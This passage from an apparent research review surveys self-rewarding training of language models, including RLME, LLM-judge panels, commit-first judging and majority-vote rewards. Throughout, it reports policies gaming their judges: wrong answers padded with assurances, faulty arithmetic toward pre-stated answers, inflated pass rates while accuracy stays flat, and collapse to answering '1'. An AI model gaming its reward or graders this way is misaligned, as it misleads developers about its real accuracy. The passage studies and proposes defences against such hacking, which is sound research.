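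Sudoku should show a large computational gap, since checking a completed grid is much easier than filling one in. Song and colleagues tested this with four-by-four puzzles. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of them, and filtering by its own verdicts added 17 points. But the versions with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained essentially nothing, apparently because they also could not check a grid reliably. On grade-school math, the smallest models also showed no gap with nearly every method of asking for a verdict. With some of these methods, the gap as a share of the possible improvement grew steadily with pre-training compute.

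Stronger judges produced larger gaps when the answering model was held fixed, but stronger answering models produced smaller gaps when the judge was held fixed, because their mistakes were harder to spot. When a model judges its own answers and improves at both tasks, these effects oppose each other, so better judging does not guarantee a larger gap.

On trivia questions the gap was below one point at every model size, even though the largest model answered 41% correctly. Song and colleagues reason that a model that never learned a fact cannot check it either.

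Davidson and colleagues' results seem to contradict this. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and trained eight models on paraphrases of them. The models learned to verify a fact before they could produce it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models lost the ability to produce the old facts before they lost the ability to verify them.

The findings are compatible because the tests differ. Davidson and colleagues showed the models a right or wrong answer and asked for a verdict. In self-training, the model judges only answers it has written itself, so training cannot reward a correct name that the model recognises but never writes. The gap also closed in most models once they had seen the facts often enough. Self-verdicts are therefore most likely to help with facts that the model recognises reliably but only sometimes recalls.

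Facts that change cause a further problem. When Davidson and colleagues retrained the models with new answers, the models stopped giving the old answers but still judged both old and new answers correct. A reward based on such verdicts would not penalise an outdated answer.

### A loop that improved style more than accuracy

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, built an influential training loop on self-verdicts. They first fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to judge answers. Each round then had five steps:

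1. A separate, fixed model wrote new prompts.
2. The model in training wrote four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scored each answer out of five, three times, and a program averaged the scores.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a preferred and a rejected answer. If their scores were equal, the program discarded the pair.
5. DPO trained the model on these pairs, and the updated model served as both writer and judge in the next round.

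On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 requests with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the model won 9.9% of comparisons before the loop, 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two. Its agreement with human rankings of answers rose from 78.7% to 81.7%. The human-ranked examples used at the start had raised agreement more, since a model trained without them agreed only 65.1% of the time.

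The average answer also more than doubled in length, which Yuan and colleagues acknowledge may have contributed to the higher win rates. When they compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote each answer, they also preferred the later models.

Accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and from 35.5% to 31.9% on trivia. Yuan and colleagues point out that their training prompts had little to do with these tests. The scoring instructions probably mattered too, because they gave points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise but had no separate point for correctness. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the method mainly helped the model make better use of its existing knowledge.

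### Training the judge, and judging single steps

The loop trained the model to write better answers but gave it no further practice at judging. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a follow-up from Meta and Berkeley, added that practice. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote seven answers to each prompt and judged each answer 11 times. For the answer whose scores varied most, the model then compared its own judgments in pairs and decided which was more accurate. DPO trained it on the best and worst judgments as well as the best and worst answers. To stop answers growing longer, the program chose the shortest answer among those with scores near the top.

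After four rounds, the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 had risen from 22.9% to 39.4%. The same loop without training on judgments raised it to 35.5%. Mathematics was among the categories that improved only slightly.

The model's judging improved less than its answers. On pairs of answers that GPT-4 had ranked, the model agreed with GPT-4 56.0% of the time at the start and 57.4% after four rounds, on a test where guessing scores 50%. When comparing judgments, it also became strongly biased toward the one with the higher score, preferring it 97.7% of the time after one round of training, up from 63.0%. The average score it gave a fixed set of answers rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of five. As in the previous section, training on judgments reinforced high scores, but the grade inflation was slower. The researchers trained the judge in only the first two rounds.

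Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, examined the weakness in mathematics and suspected that scoring a whole solution was too hard. GPT-4o agreed with people at a rate of 0.32 when it scored complete solutions and 0.88 when it chose the better of two individual steps.

Their models therefore judged one step at a time. At each point in a solution, the model wrote six possible next steps and compared them in pairs. The step with the most wins became the preferred example and was added to the solution, while the step with the fewest wins became the rejected example. The table gives average accuracy over six math benchmarks.

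| Model | What it judged | Before the loop | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Whole solutions | 51.9% | 53.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Single steps | 51.3% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | Whole solutions | 57.1% | 55.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | Single steps | 55.9% | 60.6% |

These averages give small tests the same weight as large ones. About four-fifths of the 72B model's gain from judging steps came from eight extra correct answers, three on the 30-problem AIME and five on a 40-problem contest. The evidence for the 7B model is stronger. On the much larger MATH benchmark, it gained 3.8 points from judging steps and 1.2 points from judging whole solutions.

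The method also relied on outside knowledge. Zhang and colleagues first trained the models on about 4,200 examples of judging reasoning steps. They made these with a reward model trained on PRM800K, a dataset of labelled reasoning steps, and kept only the examples on which OpenAI's o1 agreed with it. This raised the 7B model's judging accuracy from 57.2% to 92.8%. Accuracy was 92.2% after three rounds of self-training, which used the judging skill the model had gained from the labelled data and o1 but did not improve it.

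### Rewarding the probability of "Yes"

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested a simpler scheme and ran it long enough to see it fail. They call it RLME. The judge receives the problem, the full solution and the final answer extracted from it, followed by the question "Is the answer correct?" The judge writes no critique. Instead, the program reads off the probability p that its next word is "Yes", and the reward is

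r = log p

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.99 adds about 0.68 to the reward, while raising it from 0.01 to 0.5 adds about 3.9. The logarithm therefore penalises firm rejection by the judge much more than it favours certainty over mild approval. Training used six solutions per question and a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation.

Accuracy on GSM8K rose from about 30% to over 90% when Qwen3-4B-Base both wrote the solutions and judged them. It followed almost the same curve in runs that were identical except that the reward came from an answer key. Using a frozen copy of the model from the start of training as the judge, instead of the current model, made little difference. Replacing the judge with a different model had less effect than replacing the model that wrote the solutions, although accuracy peaked and then began to fall with two of the outside judges, SmolLM3 and Gemma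 3.

When Rentschler and Roberts extended the self-judged run, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic and full of assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". In one problem, a customer had ordered $15 of food and needed to reach $18 for free delivery, so the correct answer was 3. The model gave 12 as the answer before doing any work, miscalculated the order as $18, and then wrote 18 − 18 + 12 = 12.

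Rentschler and Roberts compare the judge's behaviour to acquiescence bias, the tendency of survey respondents to agree with whatever they read. Other researchers attribute the problem more specifically to the judge being shown a proposed answer before working out its own.

#### Four judges fail together

Using several judges did not stop accuracy from collapsing in Rentschler and Roberts's experiment, even though a trick that works on one judge might fail on the others. They averaged the log-probabilities from the model itself and frozen copies of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo, which made the reward smoother.

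This negative result is stronger than it may seem, because averaging logarithms gives each judge nearly a veto. If three judges put the probability of "Yes" at 0.99 and one puts it at 0.01, the reward is the same as if all four had put it at 0.31. To keep the reward high, the model had to find wrong solutions that nearly all the judges accepted. Averaging cancels mistakes that the judges make independently but not mistakes they share, and training pushes the model toward solutions that exploit the shared mistakes.

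#### A few true answers prevent the collapse

Showing the judge the correct answer on a small share of the training questions worked much better. Accuracy stayed stable throughout the longer run when the judge saw the answers to 10% of the questions, and declined only slightly when it saw 1%, or about 75 of GSM8K's roughly 7,500 training questions.

Rentschler and Roberts suggest that these examples anchor the judge's notion of correctness. But training updates the model only on the solutions it writes, not directly on its verdicts. Another possible explanation is that the reward is the logarithm of the probability of "Yes". Suppose an empty assurance raises that probability from 0.95 to 0.99 when the judge cannot see the true answer. This adds about 0.04 to the reward. When the judge can see the true answer, it might give "Yes" a probability of 0.001 for a wrong solution and 0.99 for a right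 one, a difference of 6.9 in reward. Even if the judge sees the answer on just 1% of questions, that difference averages 0.07 per question, enough to outweigh the 0.04. The model isn't told which questions have labels when it writes its solutions, so it cannot use such tricks only on the unlabeled ones.

If the reward were p instead of log p, the trick would score higher on the same figures, 0.04 to 0.01. Nobody appears to have tested this directly, and 1% may not be enough with a different reward. The experiment also covered only one model and one set of fairly easy problems.

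#### Changing the question

The wording of the judge's question also affects what the model learns. In another experiment, Rentschler and Roberts included the correct answer in the writer's prompt during training, then replaced it with a random number at test time. Models rewarded using the answer key, or the judge's reply to "Is the answer correct?", tended to invent reasoning that led to the planted number. A third model earned its reward when the judge agreed that the solution led logically from the question to an answer, whether or not that answer was correct. This model largely ignored the planted number and solved over 80% of the problems.

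Training on the model's own verdicts can also lower accuracy. On reading-comprehension tasks, Rentschler and Roberts combined an answer-key reward with verdicts on whether the supplied text supported the answer. The combined reward raised scores from 61.8% to 70.4% on a test of whether the model follows the text even when the text contradicts common knowledge. But average accuracy on the ordinary reading tasks fell from 62.1% to 57.0%. Nearly two-thirds of that loss came from DROP, a dataset that requires calculations with numbers in the text.

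### New ability or better use of the old

Part of the rise from 30% to over 90% may come from better formatting rather than better mathematics. RLME counts a solution as correct only if a program can extract the right number from a box at the end, and it instructs the judge to mark an answer wrong if bad formatting prevents its extraction. A model that solves a problem but omits the box therefore scores zero until training teaches it to use one.

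Song and colleagues found this effect in their own experiments on GSM8K. After one round of self-training, two Qwen-1.5 models were more accurate than the filtered answers they had learned from. The extra gain came from following the required answer format. Before training, accuracy was higher under a lenient scorer, which accepted the right number anywhere in the text, than under the strict one. The difference disappeared after the first round. Scoring the RLME runs both ways would show how much of their gain has the same cause. The matching curve for the answer-key runs does not show this, because an answer key also rewards good formatting.

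Another test is pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. If training only makes a model's existing right answers more frequent, pass@1 will rise but pass@k for large k will not. Song and colleagues found that over repeated rounds of training, pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k, which suggests that the model had stopped producing some rare right answers that it could not correctly grade.

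The gap also shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, regardless of model size. The earlier example, in which the judge accepted 32 right answers and 18 wrong ones, helps explain why. A consistent judge will accept all 50 again in the next round, so filtering them again removes none of the wrong answers. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new solutions and can produce new kinds of error that the judge accepts. That would explain why one experiment plateaued and the other collapsed.

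The results of self-training also depend on the model's starting ability. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that a 1B-parameter Gemma model failed to improve by revising its own work and often changed correct solutions to wrong ones. A 4B model improved itself on logic puzzles with two or three characters, but without labels it could not progress to puzzles with six to eight. Models with at least 12B parameters came closer to the results of training with true answers.

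But a larger model may not improve even at first. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on its own verdicts about GSM8K answers. In three of five runs, the share of answers the model accepted rose from about 65% to over 80%, while accuracy stayed near 24%.

*Critique-GRPO* (2025) provides the best evidence that self-critique can give a model new abilities. A model trained to critique and revise its own solutions outperformed one trained with ordinary GRPO-style methods on two years of AIME problems, at every k from 1 to 256. If self-critique only made existing answers more likely, this advantage should have vanished at large k. However, the method also used a numerical reward, so the result shows that self-critique can help a model explore when another signal identifies the successes, not that a model can learn new mathematics from its own verdicts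 alone.

### Self-critique in larger training systems

Moonshot AI used the same kind of combination to train its Kimi K2 model. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), answer keys, tests and other checks determine the rewards for math, logic and coding tasks. For tasks without a checkable answer, such as creative writing and open-ended questions, K2 writes several responses and ranks them itself by comparing pairs against written criteria. Some criteria describe the company's general values, some are meant to prevent reward hacking, and human annotators wrote others for particular kinds of request.

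Moonshot first used a mixture of open and in-house preference data to train K2 as a judge. During reinforcement learning, it kept updating the judge with K2's latest answers to questions that have checkable solutions. This was meant to make the judge better at assessing essays by keeping it accurate on math. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* credits this arrangement with gains across many areas, but K2's training combined so many methods that the final model's performance is weak evidence for the effect of this one. Moonshot also trained a separate judge to detect unsupported factual claims by checking each sentence against the text supplied to the model.

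DeepSeek's proof-writing system, described earlier, also ties self-assessment to outside evidence, through a verifier first trained on expert grades. Smaller projects have made similar choices. In *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), the model writes its own marking criteria before it answers. The model could earn an easy reward by writing trivial criteria, so the method also scores the answer against a reference set.

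*Grad2Reward* (2026) found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained nearly as well when it judged its own answers as when much larger models judged them. The paper's four benchmarks consist of open-ended questions, many of them medical or scientific, so the result is more about the quality of long answers than about accuracy on questions with a single checkable answer.

*AudioRSI* (2026), which trains models to reason about sound, adds a self-critique score to a reward for the correct final answer. The model compares the reasoning in its own solutions, two at a time. A solution gets one point for a win and half a point for a tie, and its score is the average over all its comparisons. This lets training distinguish between solutions that reach the same answer. Both rewards have a weight of 1. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer none, a wrong solution that wins every comparison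 earns as much as a correct one that loses them all. With a weight below 1 on the self-critique score, every correct solution would earn more than any wrong one.

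## Why a judge that is shown an answer accepts convincing errors

In one of Rentschler and Roberts's runs, the judge approved a solution that used faulty arithmetic to reach an answer it had already stated. Zhou's *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (July 2026) offers an explanation. A judge that reads a proposed answer before working out its own tends to assess whether the answer is plausible, and a model can learn to write wrong answers that look plausible. Zhou measured how many wrong answers a judge accepts, trained models with its verdicts as the reward, and tested a fix.

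### How a judge can accept 72% of answers when 21% are right

Let a be the policy's accuracy. Let t be the true-positive rate, the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and let f be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The judge's pass rate, the share of all answers that it accepts, is

pass rate = a·t + (1 − a)·f

Before training, Zhou's 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered 20.9% of GSM8K questions correctly. As the judge of its own answers, it accepted 96.4% of the right ones and 65.1% of the wrong ones, so its pass rate was

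0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.201 + 0.515 = 0.716

More than 70% of the answers the judge accepted were wrong. Judges often err by accepting wrong answers. In *SLMJury* (2026), this accounted for about 60–65% of mistakes among the three best small judges.

The judge–truth gap is the pass rate minus the accuracy, or 0.507 here. Subtracting a from the formula gives

gap = (1 − a)·f − a·(1 − t)

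The first term is the share of answers that are wrong but accepted, and the second is the share that are right but rejected. Since f cannot exceed 1 and the subtracted term cannot be negative, the gap cannot exceed 1 − a. The gap can be at most 79 points for a model that is right 21% of the time, and at most 5 points for one that is right 95% of the time. This limit holds for any judge, but we cannot use it to predict how close training will bring the gap to it.

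In the pass-rate formula, if t and f stay fixed, a one-point increase in accuracy raises the pass rate by t − f, or about 0.31 points in Zhou's example. A one-point increase in the false-positive rate raises it by 1 − a, or 0.79 points. If the judge accepted every wrong answer, the pass rate would rise by 28 points with no improvement in accuracy.

### Training against the judge

Zhou trained the model in two rounds. In each round, the policy wrote four answers to each of 128 questions, and the same model scored them from 0 to 1 using the question, the final answer and the working, but no answer key. Zhou then used DPO to train a LoRA adapter on pairs in which one answer scored at least 0.5 and the other scored less.

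A program measured accuracy by comparing the policy's final answers on GSM8K's 1,319 test questions with the true answers. This check never entered the judge's prompt or the reward.

Across three runs with different random seeds, the pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while accuracy stayed near 0.20. By then the judge must have been accepting more than nine in ten wrong answers, even though it had been instructed to grade strictly and solve each problem independently.

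In a control experiment, Zhou chose the training pairs by exact match with the true answer. Accuracy rose by three points and the inflation did not appear, so the judge's verdicts caused the inflation, not DPO. The small gain shows that this training could raise accuracy only slightly even with a perfect reward, so the flat accuracy is weaker evidence against the judge than the rising pass rate.

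Larger models had the same problem. The table shows averages over three seeds on a somewhat easier set of 128 test questions. The last column is 100% minus the accuracy after training.

| Qwen3 model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Pass rate after | Gap after | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 18.0% | 15.9% | 79.4% | 63.5 points | 84.1 points |
| 4B | 30.5% | 29.9% | 90.9% | 60.9 points | 70.1 points |
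| 8B | 32.0% | 33.1% | 95.1% | 62.0 points | 66.9 points |
| 14B | 42.2% | 39.1% | 92.2% | 53.1 points | 60.9 points |

The Gemma runs mentioned in the previous section repeated the experiment with another model family. In the three runs where the pass rate rose, the false-positive rate climbed from 54% to between 75% and 82%. Answers also grew longer, and the share that hit the length limit rose from 14% to more than 40%. In the other two runs, neither the pass rate nor the false-positive rate rose. Chance therefore plays a part in whether a model starts gaming its judge, and one run without gaming is weak evidence that a set-up is safe.

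### When the model can reason

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by switching off the policy's reasoning mode and requiring a fixed reply format. The format put the final answer before the working, so the model probably had to state a number before calculating it. When the same 4B model could reason, it solved 93% of the problems. At that accuracy the gap cannot exceed seven points, and Zhou found only a small gap when the policy could reason. The large gaps therefore apply to models that are often wrong, as a model would be on problems near the limit of its ability.

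Zhou's coding test came closer to that situation. Qwen3-1.7B reasoned at length about 120 recent programming problems, and about 70% of its valid programs were still wrong. As judge, it accepted 44.5% of the wrong ones. Zhou then used best-of-n sampling in place of training. Choosing the program the judge rated highest out of 16, instead of taking a single sample, widened the gap from 20 to 59 points, while the share that passed hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%. Changing the judge's instructions from strict to lenient also moved a Llama judge's gap from −11 to +72 points on the same programs.

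Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used GRPO to train two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, against separate, frozen judges. The models wrote out full solutions to GSM8K problems. In 12 pairings of trained model and judge, average held-out accuracy never rose more than four points above its starting level, but the judge's acceptance rate rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 judge came to accept 100% of the smaller model's solutions, while that model's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%.

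Most of the accepted errors were in solutions that looked ordinary. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. A 7-billion-parameter judge accepted a solution in which the policy correctly found 8 for Peter and 28 for Quincy, but then added 5 + 8 + 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

An answer-key reward raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judge was at least part of the reason that model had not improved. For the smaller policy, the gain was 2.2 points, which is within the margin of error, so its flat accuracy may come from the short training run.

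Wang also found that accuracy on the training samples rose in 11 of the 12 pairings, which a developer could mistake for learning. In the four pairings that Wang checked, most of this rise came from the policy giving its most likely answer more often, though that answer was about as accurate as before.

Rentschler and Roberts's model, by contrast, improved greatly on the same benchmark before its accuracy collapsed. The results may differ partly because Wang's policies had already trained on 2,000 worked solutions and so had less to gain from learning the answer format.

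A judge's verdicts can also improve a model that reasons well. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style math, with its private reasoning intact. The judge was a frozen copy of the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the validation problems itself. The trained model's accuracy started slightly below that level, peaked at 72.6%, and then fell as the model learned to exploit the judge. Someone without labels would not have known when to stop training. Training with an answer-key reward instead reached 77.3%.

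### Why more judges do not help much

Zhou rescored the 4B model's answers with judges that were not used in its training. After self-training, a Llama judge accepted 57% of the model's wrong answers, up from 48%, and a Gemma judge accepted 92%, up from 76%. A larger Qwen3 judge, with 14 billion parameters, accepted 77%.

Requiring the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges to all accept an answer still let through 55% of the wrong answers in one seed and an average of 65% across three seeds. In the seed with 55%, the strictest judge alone accepted 57%, so adding the other two blocked only two more wrong answers in every hundred. Judges with the same error rates but independent mistakes would have let through 47%.

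Zhou's explanation is that all the judges respond to the answer's plausibility. Suppose three judges each accept a clumsy wrong answer 60% of the time and a polished one 95%. Even if their verdicts are otherwise independent, all three accept the clumsy answer 22% of the time (0.6³) and the polished one 86% (0.95³). A stricter voting rule lowers both figures, but polishing a wrong answer still raises its chance of passing.

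When Zhou used the panel's unanimous verdict as the training reward, the share of wrong answers that passed rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy did not change. The share of wrong answers accepted by a 14B judge outside the panel also rose, from 56% to 85%. Rentschler and Roberts's average of four judges had failed in a similar way.

Judges make many of the same mistakes even when nobody has trained a model against them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. To measure how much the judges' errors overlapped, Kohli used the formula

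effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people, who were themselves divided on many items, so some of these shared errors may be reasonable disagreements. Zhou's three judges had correlations of 0.29 to 0.38 on wrong answers, which by the same formula makes them worth between 1.7 and 1.9 votes.

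An error that fools one judge does not always fool another. Wang showed a 3-billion-parameter Llama judge wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges. Errors that policies had learned against the smallest Qwen judge rarely fooled the Llama judge, but errors learned against the two larger Qwen judges sometimes did. A second judge can therefore catch some of the errors that fool the first, but how many depends on the judges and on how the policy was trained.

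### Whether judges favour their own answers

Judges from other model families also accept these errors, so a model's preference for its own answers cannot be the whole explanation. That preference could still lead a model to accept more of them when it judges itself.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, asked models to choose between their own answer and another model's, on questions with known answers. Models that answered more accurately were generally better judges, and when strong models preferred their own answers, those answers were usually right. But when Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and the other model was right, Qwen still chose its own answer 86% of the time on the MATH500 problems and 73% of the time on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

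A judge may prefer its own wrong answers because it fails to spot mistakes on questions it gets wrong, including other models' mistakes, rather than because it favours itself. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. The judges often preferred the substitute too, which accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference on average. With this control, self-preference almost vanished on MATH500, but some remained on MMLU, where Llama-3.3-70B was still 23 points more likely to choose its own wrong answer than a substitute.

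The two studies had different results on whether reasoning before the verdict helps. Chen and colleagues found that it reduced harmful self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues, using the substitute answers as a baseline, found that the benefit was inconsistent and that Qwen judges sometimes became more biased.

Judges also accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), which compared 37 models on nine benchmarks. Similar models probably fail on many of the same questions, which could explain this even if judges can't recognise their own writing. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and from their own family, but slightly fewer from other families.

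Filtering with a judge from another model family therefore tends to improve accuracy more than self-judging does. But using a different family is not enough to make the judge safe as a training reward. When Zhou trained a Qwen policy against a Llama judge, the gap was still about 40 points at the end.

### Making the judge answer first

Telling the judge to check more carefully did not solve the problem. Zhou instructed it to recompute the answer and to reject when uncertain, but the proposed answer was already in its prompt, and the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers from the trained policy.

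Zhou then made the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one. The proposed answer passed only if the two matched. This method, called commit-first judging, cut the false-positive rate from 71.9% to 1.2%, even though the judge could still see the proposed answer from the start. The test used 128 questions, so 1.2% is about one wrong answer. A Llama judge also improved greatly, to a false-positive rate of 3.5% over three seeds.

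A stricter version hides the proposed answer from the judge and accepts it only if it matches the judge's own solution. On the full test set, this blind check accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones.

These methods work because the judge can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. If its own answer does not depend on the proposed one, this cannot happen more often than the judge is wrong:

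f ≤ 1 − s

Here s is the judge's accuracy in solving the questions the policy got wrong. Zhou's judge solved 93% of problems overall, which puts the limit at about 7%. The measured rate was lower because two wrong answers to the same question often differ.

The judge with the recomputing instruction was not working independently of the proposed answers, because its false-positive rate of 0.719 was about ten times the same limit of 0.07. From the excess, 0.719 − 0.07 = 0.649, Zhou used an inequality from information theory to calculate that the judge took at least 2 × 0.649² = 0.84 nats, or 1.2 bits, of information from each proposed answer on average.

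Using the blind check as the training reward stopped the inflation. Over three seeds, the check accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, while the false-positive rate of the judge that saw the answers rose from 65% to 89% on the same questions. The blind check also prevented inflation in all three runs with a Gemma policy and Qwen3-4B solving the problems.

Accuracy stayed flat in both experiments. A reward that agrees so closely with the answer key should improve accuracy about as much as rewarding with the key itself, which added only three points in Zhou's control. A gain of that size would be hard to detect on 128 questions. The repair makes the reward reflect whether answers are correct, but these experiments do not show that it can make the model better at math.

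Some of the drop in false positives may come from letting the judge reason for longer. In the Gemma experiment, the blind solver could reason for up to 2,048 tokens, while the judge that saw the answer had only 256.

### When the judge's own answer is wrong

Commit-first judging can backfire if the judge cannot solve the task. In Zhou's coding test, the judge selected the best of 16 programs. Committing first narrowed the gap from 38 to 23 points for an 8B judge, but widened it from 59 to 64 points for a 1.7B judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

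*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) found the same weakness in a much stronger judge. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote short Python programs in batches of eight, and a search kept the two best to guide the next batch. Half of each program's score came from tests that the search could see, and half from Claude Opus 4.8 as judge. Hidden tests measured whether the programs were correct.

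One task was to merge number ranges that touch or overlap. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs scored highly but failed the hidden tests. One winning program merged the range 1–2 with the range 3–4, which do not touch. The judge identified this merge, described it as correct, and gave the program full marks. With commit-first judging, high-scoring failures fell to zero in both runs.

On another task, reading durations from text, the number of high-scoring failures rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The judge's own solution accepted badly formed input, so programs with the same fault matched it. In one run, the programs ended with the same score on the hidden tests as the judge's solution.

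Gozel suggests having the judge solve a sample of tasks before relying on it, and checking its solutions with hidden tests. This costs only pennies. Opus solved the range-merging task in one of three attempts, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it every time. As an ordinary judge on that task, Haiku let through only 4 high-scoring failures out of 96. Neither model ever solved the duration task, where committing first had made judging worse.

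The study is small, with four tasks and one family of judges. Gozel is also founding a company that assesses automated evaluators. The range-merging result looks partly lucky, because the judge solves each task only once before scoring begins, and with a success rate of one in three it could easily have committed to a wrong solution.

None of the 24 relevant default set-ups that Gozel examined in popular evaluation software used commit-first judging either. Nine had the judge work through the problem with the proposed answer already in view, the approach that had failed in Zhou's test. All nine used an instruction copied from the same original prompt, including its typing error.

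The method is also limited to questions whose answers can be matched. GSM8K answers are single numbers, but when a question has many good answers, a judge that uses its own as the answer key may reject the others. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports a related effect in a judge that lacked the relevant source material. The judge flagged 20% of correct answers as faulty when it saw only the answer, and 54% when it also saw the question. The paper suggests that the judge used the question to form its own expected answer and graded against that.

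A critic could help where answers are hard to match to an answer key. In Kenton and colleagues' debate training, the policy also learns to argue against its own solutions, and the judge reads the criticism before deciding. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and held up longer as training continued. Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge's reward and the answer key's.

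So far the evidence for this approach comes from math problems with known answers. The critic can also game the judge. Without a word limit, its criticisms grew long and persuaded the judge to reject almost every solution, right or wrong. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less space to explain subtle errors.

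## Agreement and confidence as stand-ins for correctness

A program computes rewards for self-agreement from the model's other answers to the same question, and rewards for confidence from the probabilities the model gave to its own words as it wrote them. Neither involves checking whether the answer is right. Both take little extra computation, because training already produces several answers to each question along with their probabilities. These rewards work if the model is more consistent and more confident when it is right.

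### Votes and probabilities

For majority voting, a program extracts the final answer from each of n solutions, a_1 to a_n, and finds the most common one. The reward of solution i is

r_i = 1 if a_i is the most common answer, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a model answers two questions eight times each. The first asks for 15% of 80, which is 12. The second, a well-known trick question, asks what a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The answer is 5 cents, but 10 cents comes to mind first. The table shows the advantages under voting and under an answer key.

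| Question | Answer | Times given | Advantage from voting | Advantage from the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% of 80 | 12 (right) | 5 | +0.375 | +0.375 |
| 15% of 80 | three different wrong answers | 1 each | −0.625 | −0.625 |
| Price of the ball | 10 cents (wrong) | 6 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Price of the ball | 5 cents (right) | 2 | −0.75 | +0.75 |

On the first question, rewarding answers that match the vote has the same effect as grading with an answer key, but on the second it trains the model toward a wrong answer.

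A wrong majority usually does less damage than this because, as *CoRE* (2026) points out, many wrong answers also disagree with the majority and rightly go unrewarded. If 6 of 32 answers share one error, 3 are right and 23 have scattered errors, voting still gives the correct reward to those 23. Most of the incorrect rewards are points for wrong answers, as are 6 of the 9 here. *TRUER* (2026), an audit of majority-vote rewards on math problems, found that such false positives made up most of the errors and that the rewards did not become consistently more accurate during training.

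Confidence rewards don't need a final answer that a program can compare. The best known is self-certainty, which *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) put in place of the external reward in GRPO. At each point in an answer, the model has a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Self-certainty measures how far these probabilities are from a uniform distribution U, in which every token is equally likely, and averages over the answer:

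self-certainty(y) = (1/|y|) Σ_t KL(U ‖ π(· | x, y_<t))

Here x is the question, |y| is the length of the answer in tokens, and π(· | x, y_<t) is the distribution over the next token given the question and the answer so far. Related methods reward low entropy, another measure of how concentrated the distribution is, or a high probability for the whole answer. The values below are for a single step with a four-token vocabulary.

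| Probabilities of the four tokens | Self-certainty | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.08 | 0.17 |

Unlike the stated confidence in RLCR, this confidence is never checked against the correct answer, so a model gets the same reward for a confident wrong answer as for an equally confident right one.

### From matching the answer key to answering "1"

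*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) tests how long majority voting can replace an answer key, using a method the researchers call Self-Rewarded Training. At each step, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems, and an algorithm closely related to REINFORCE updated the model. The researchers trained on three sets of problems and measured accuracy on three separate sets of contest problems.

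At its peak, Self-Rewarded Training roughly doubled the model's accuracy with every training set. On MATH and old AIME problems, it essentially matched the peak of training with true answers. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 contest problems, it did about as well as training with true answers at first, but peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. Training with true answers kept improving, and its final performance was higher, with Self-Rewarded Training's peak reaching only about 75% of it.

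The training reward jumped just as accuracy fell. After 1,200 steps the model responded to every problem with incoherent text followed by the final answer 1.

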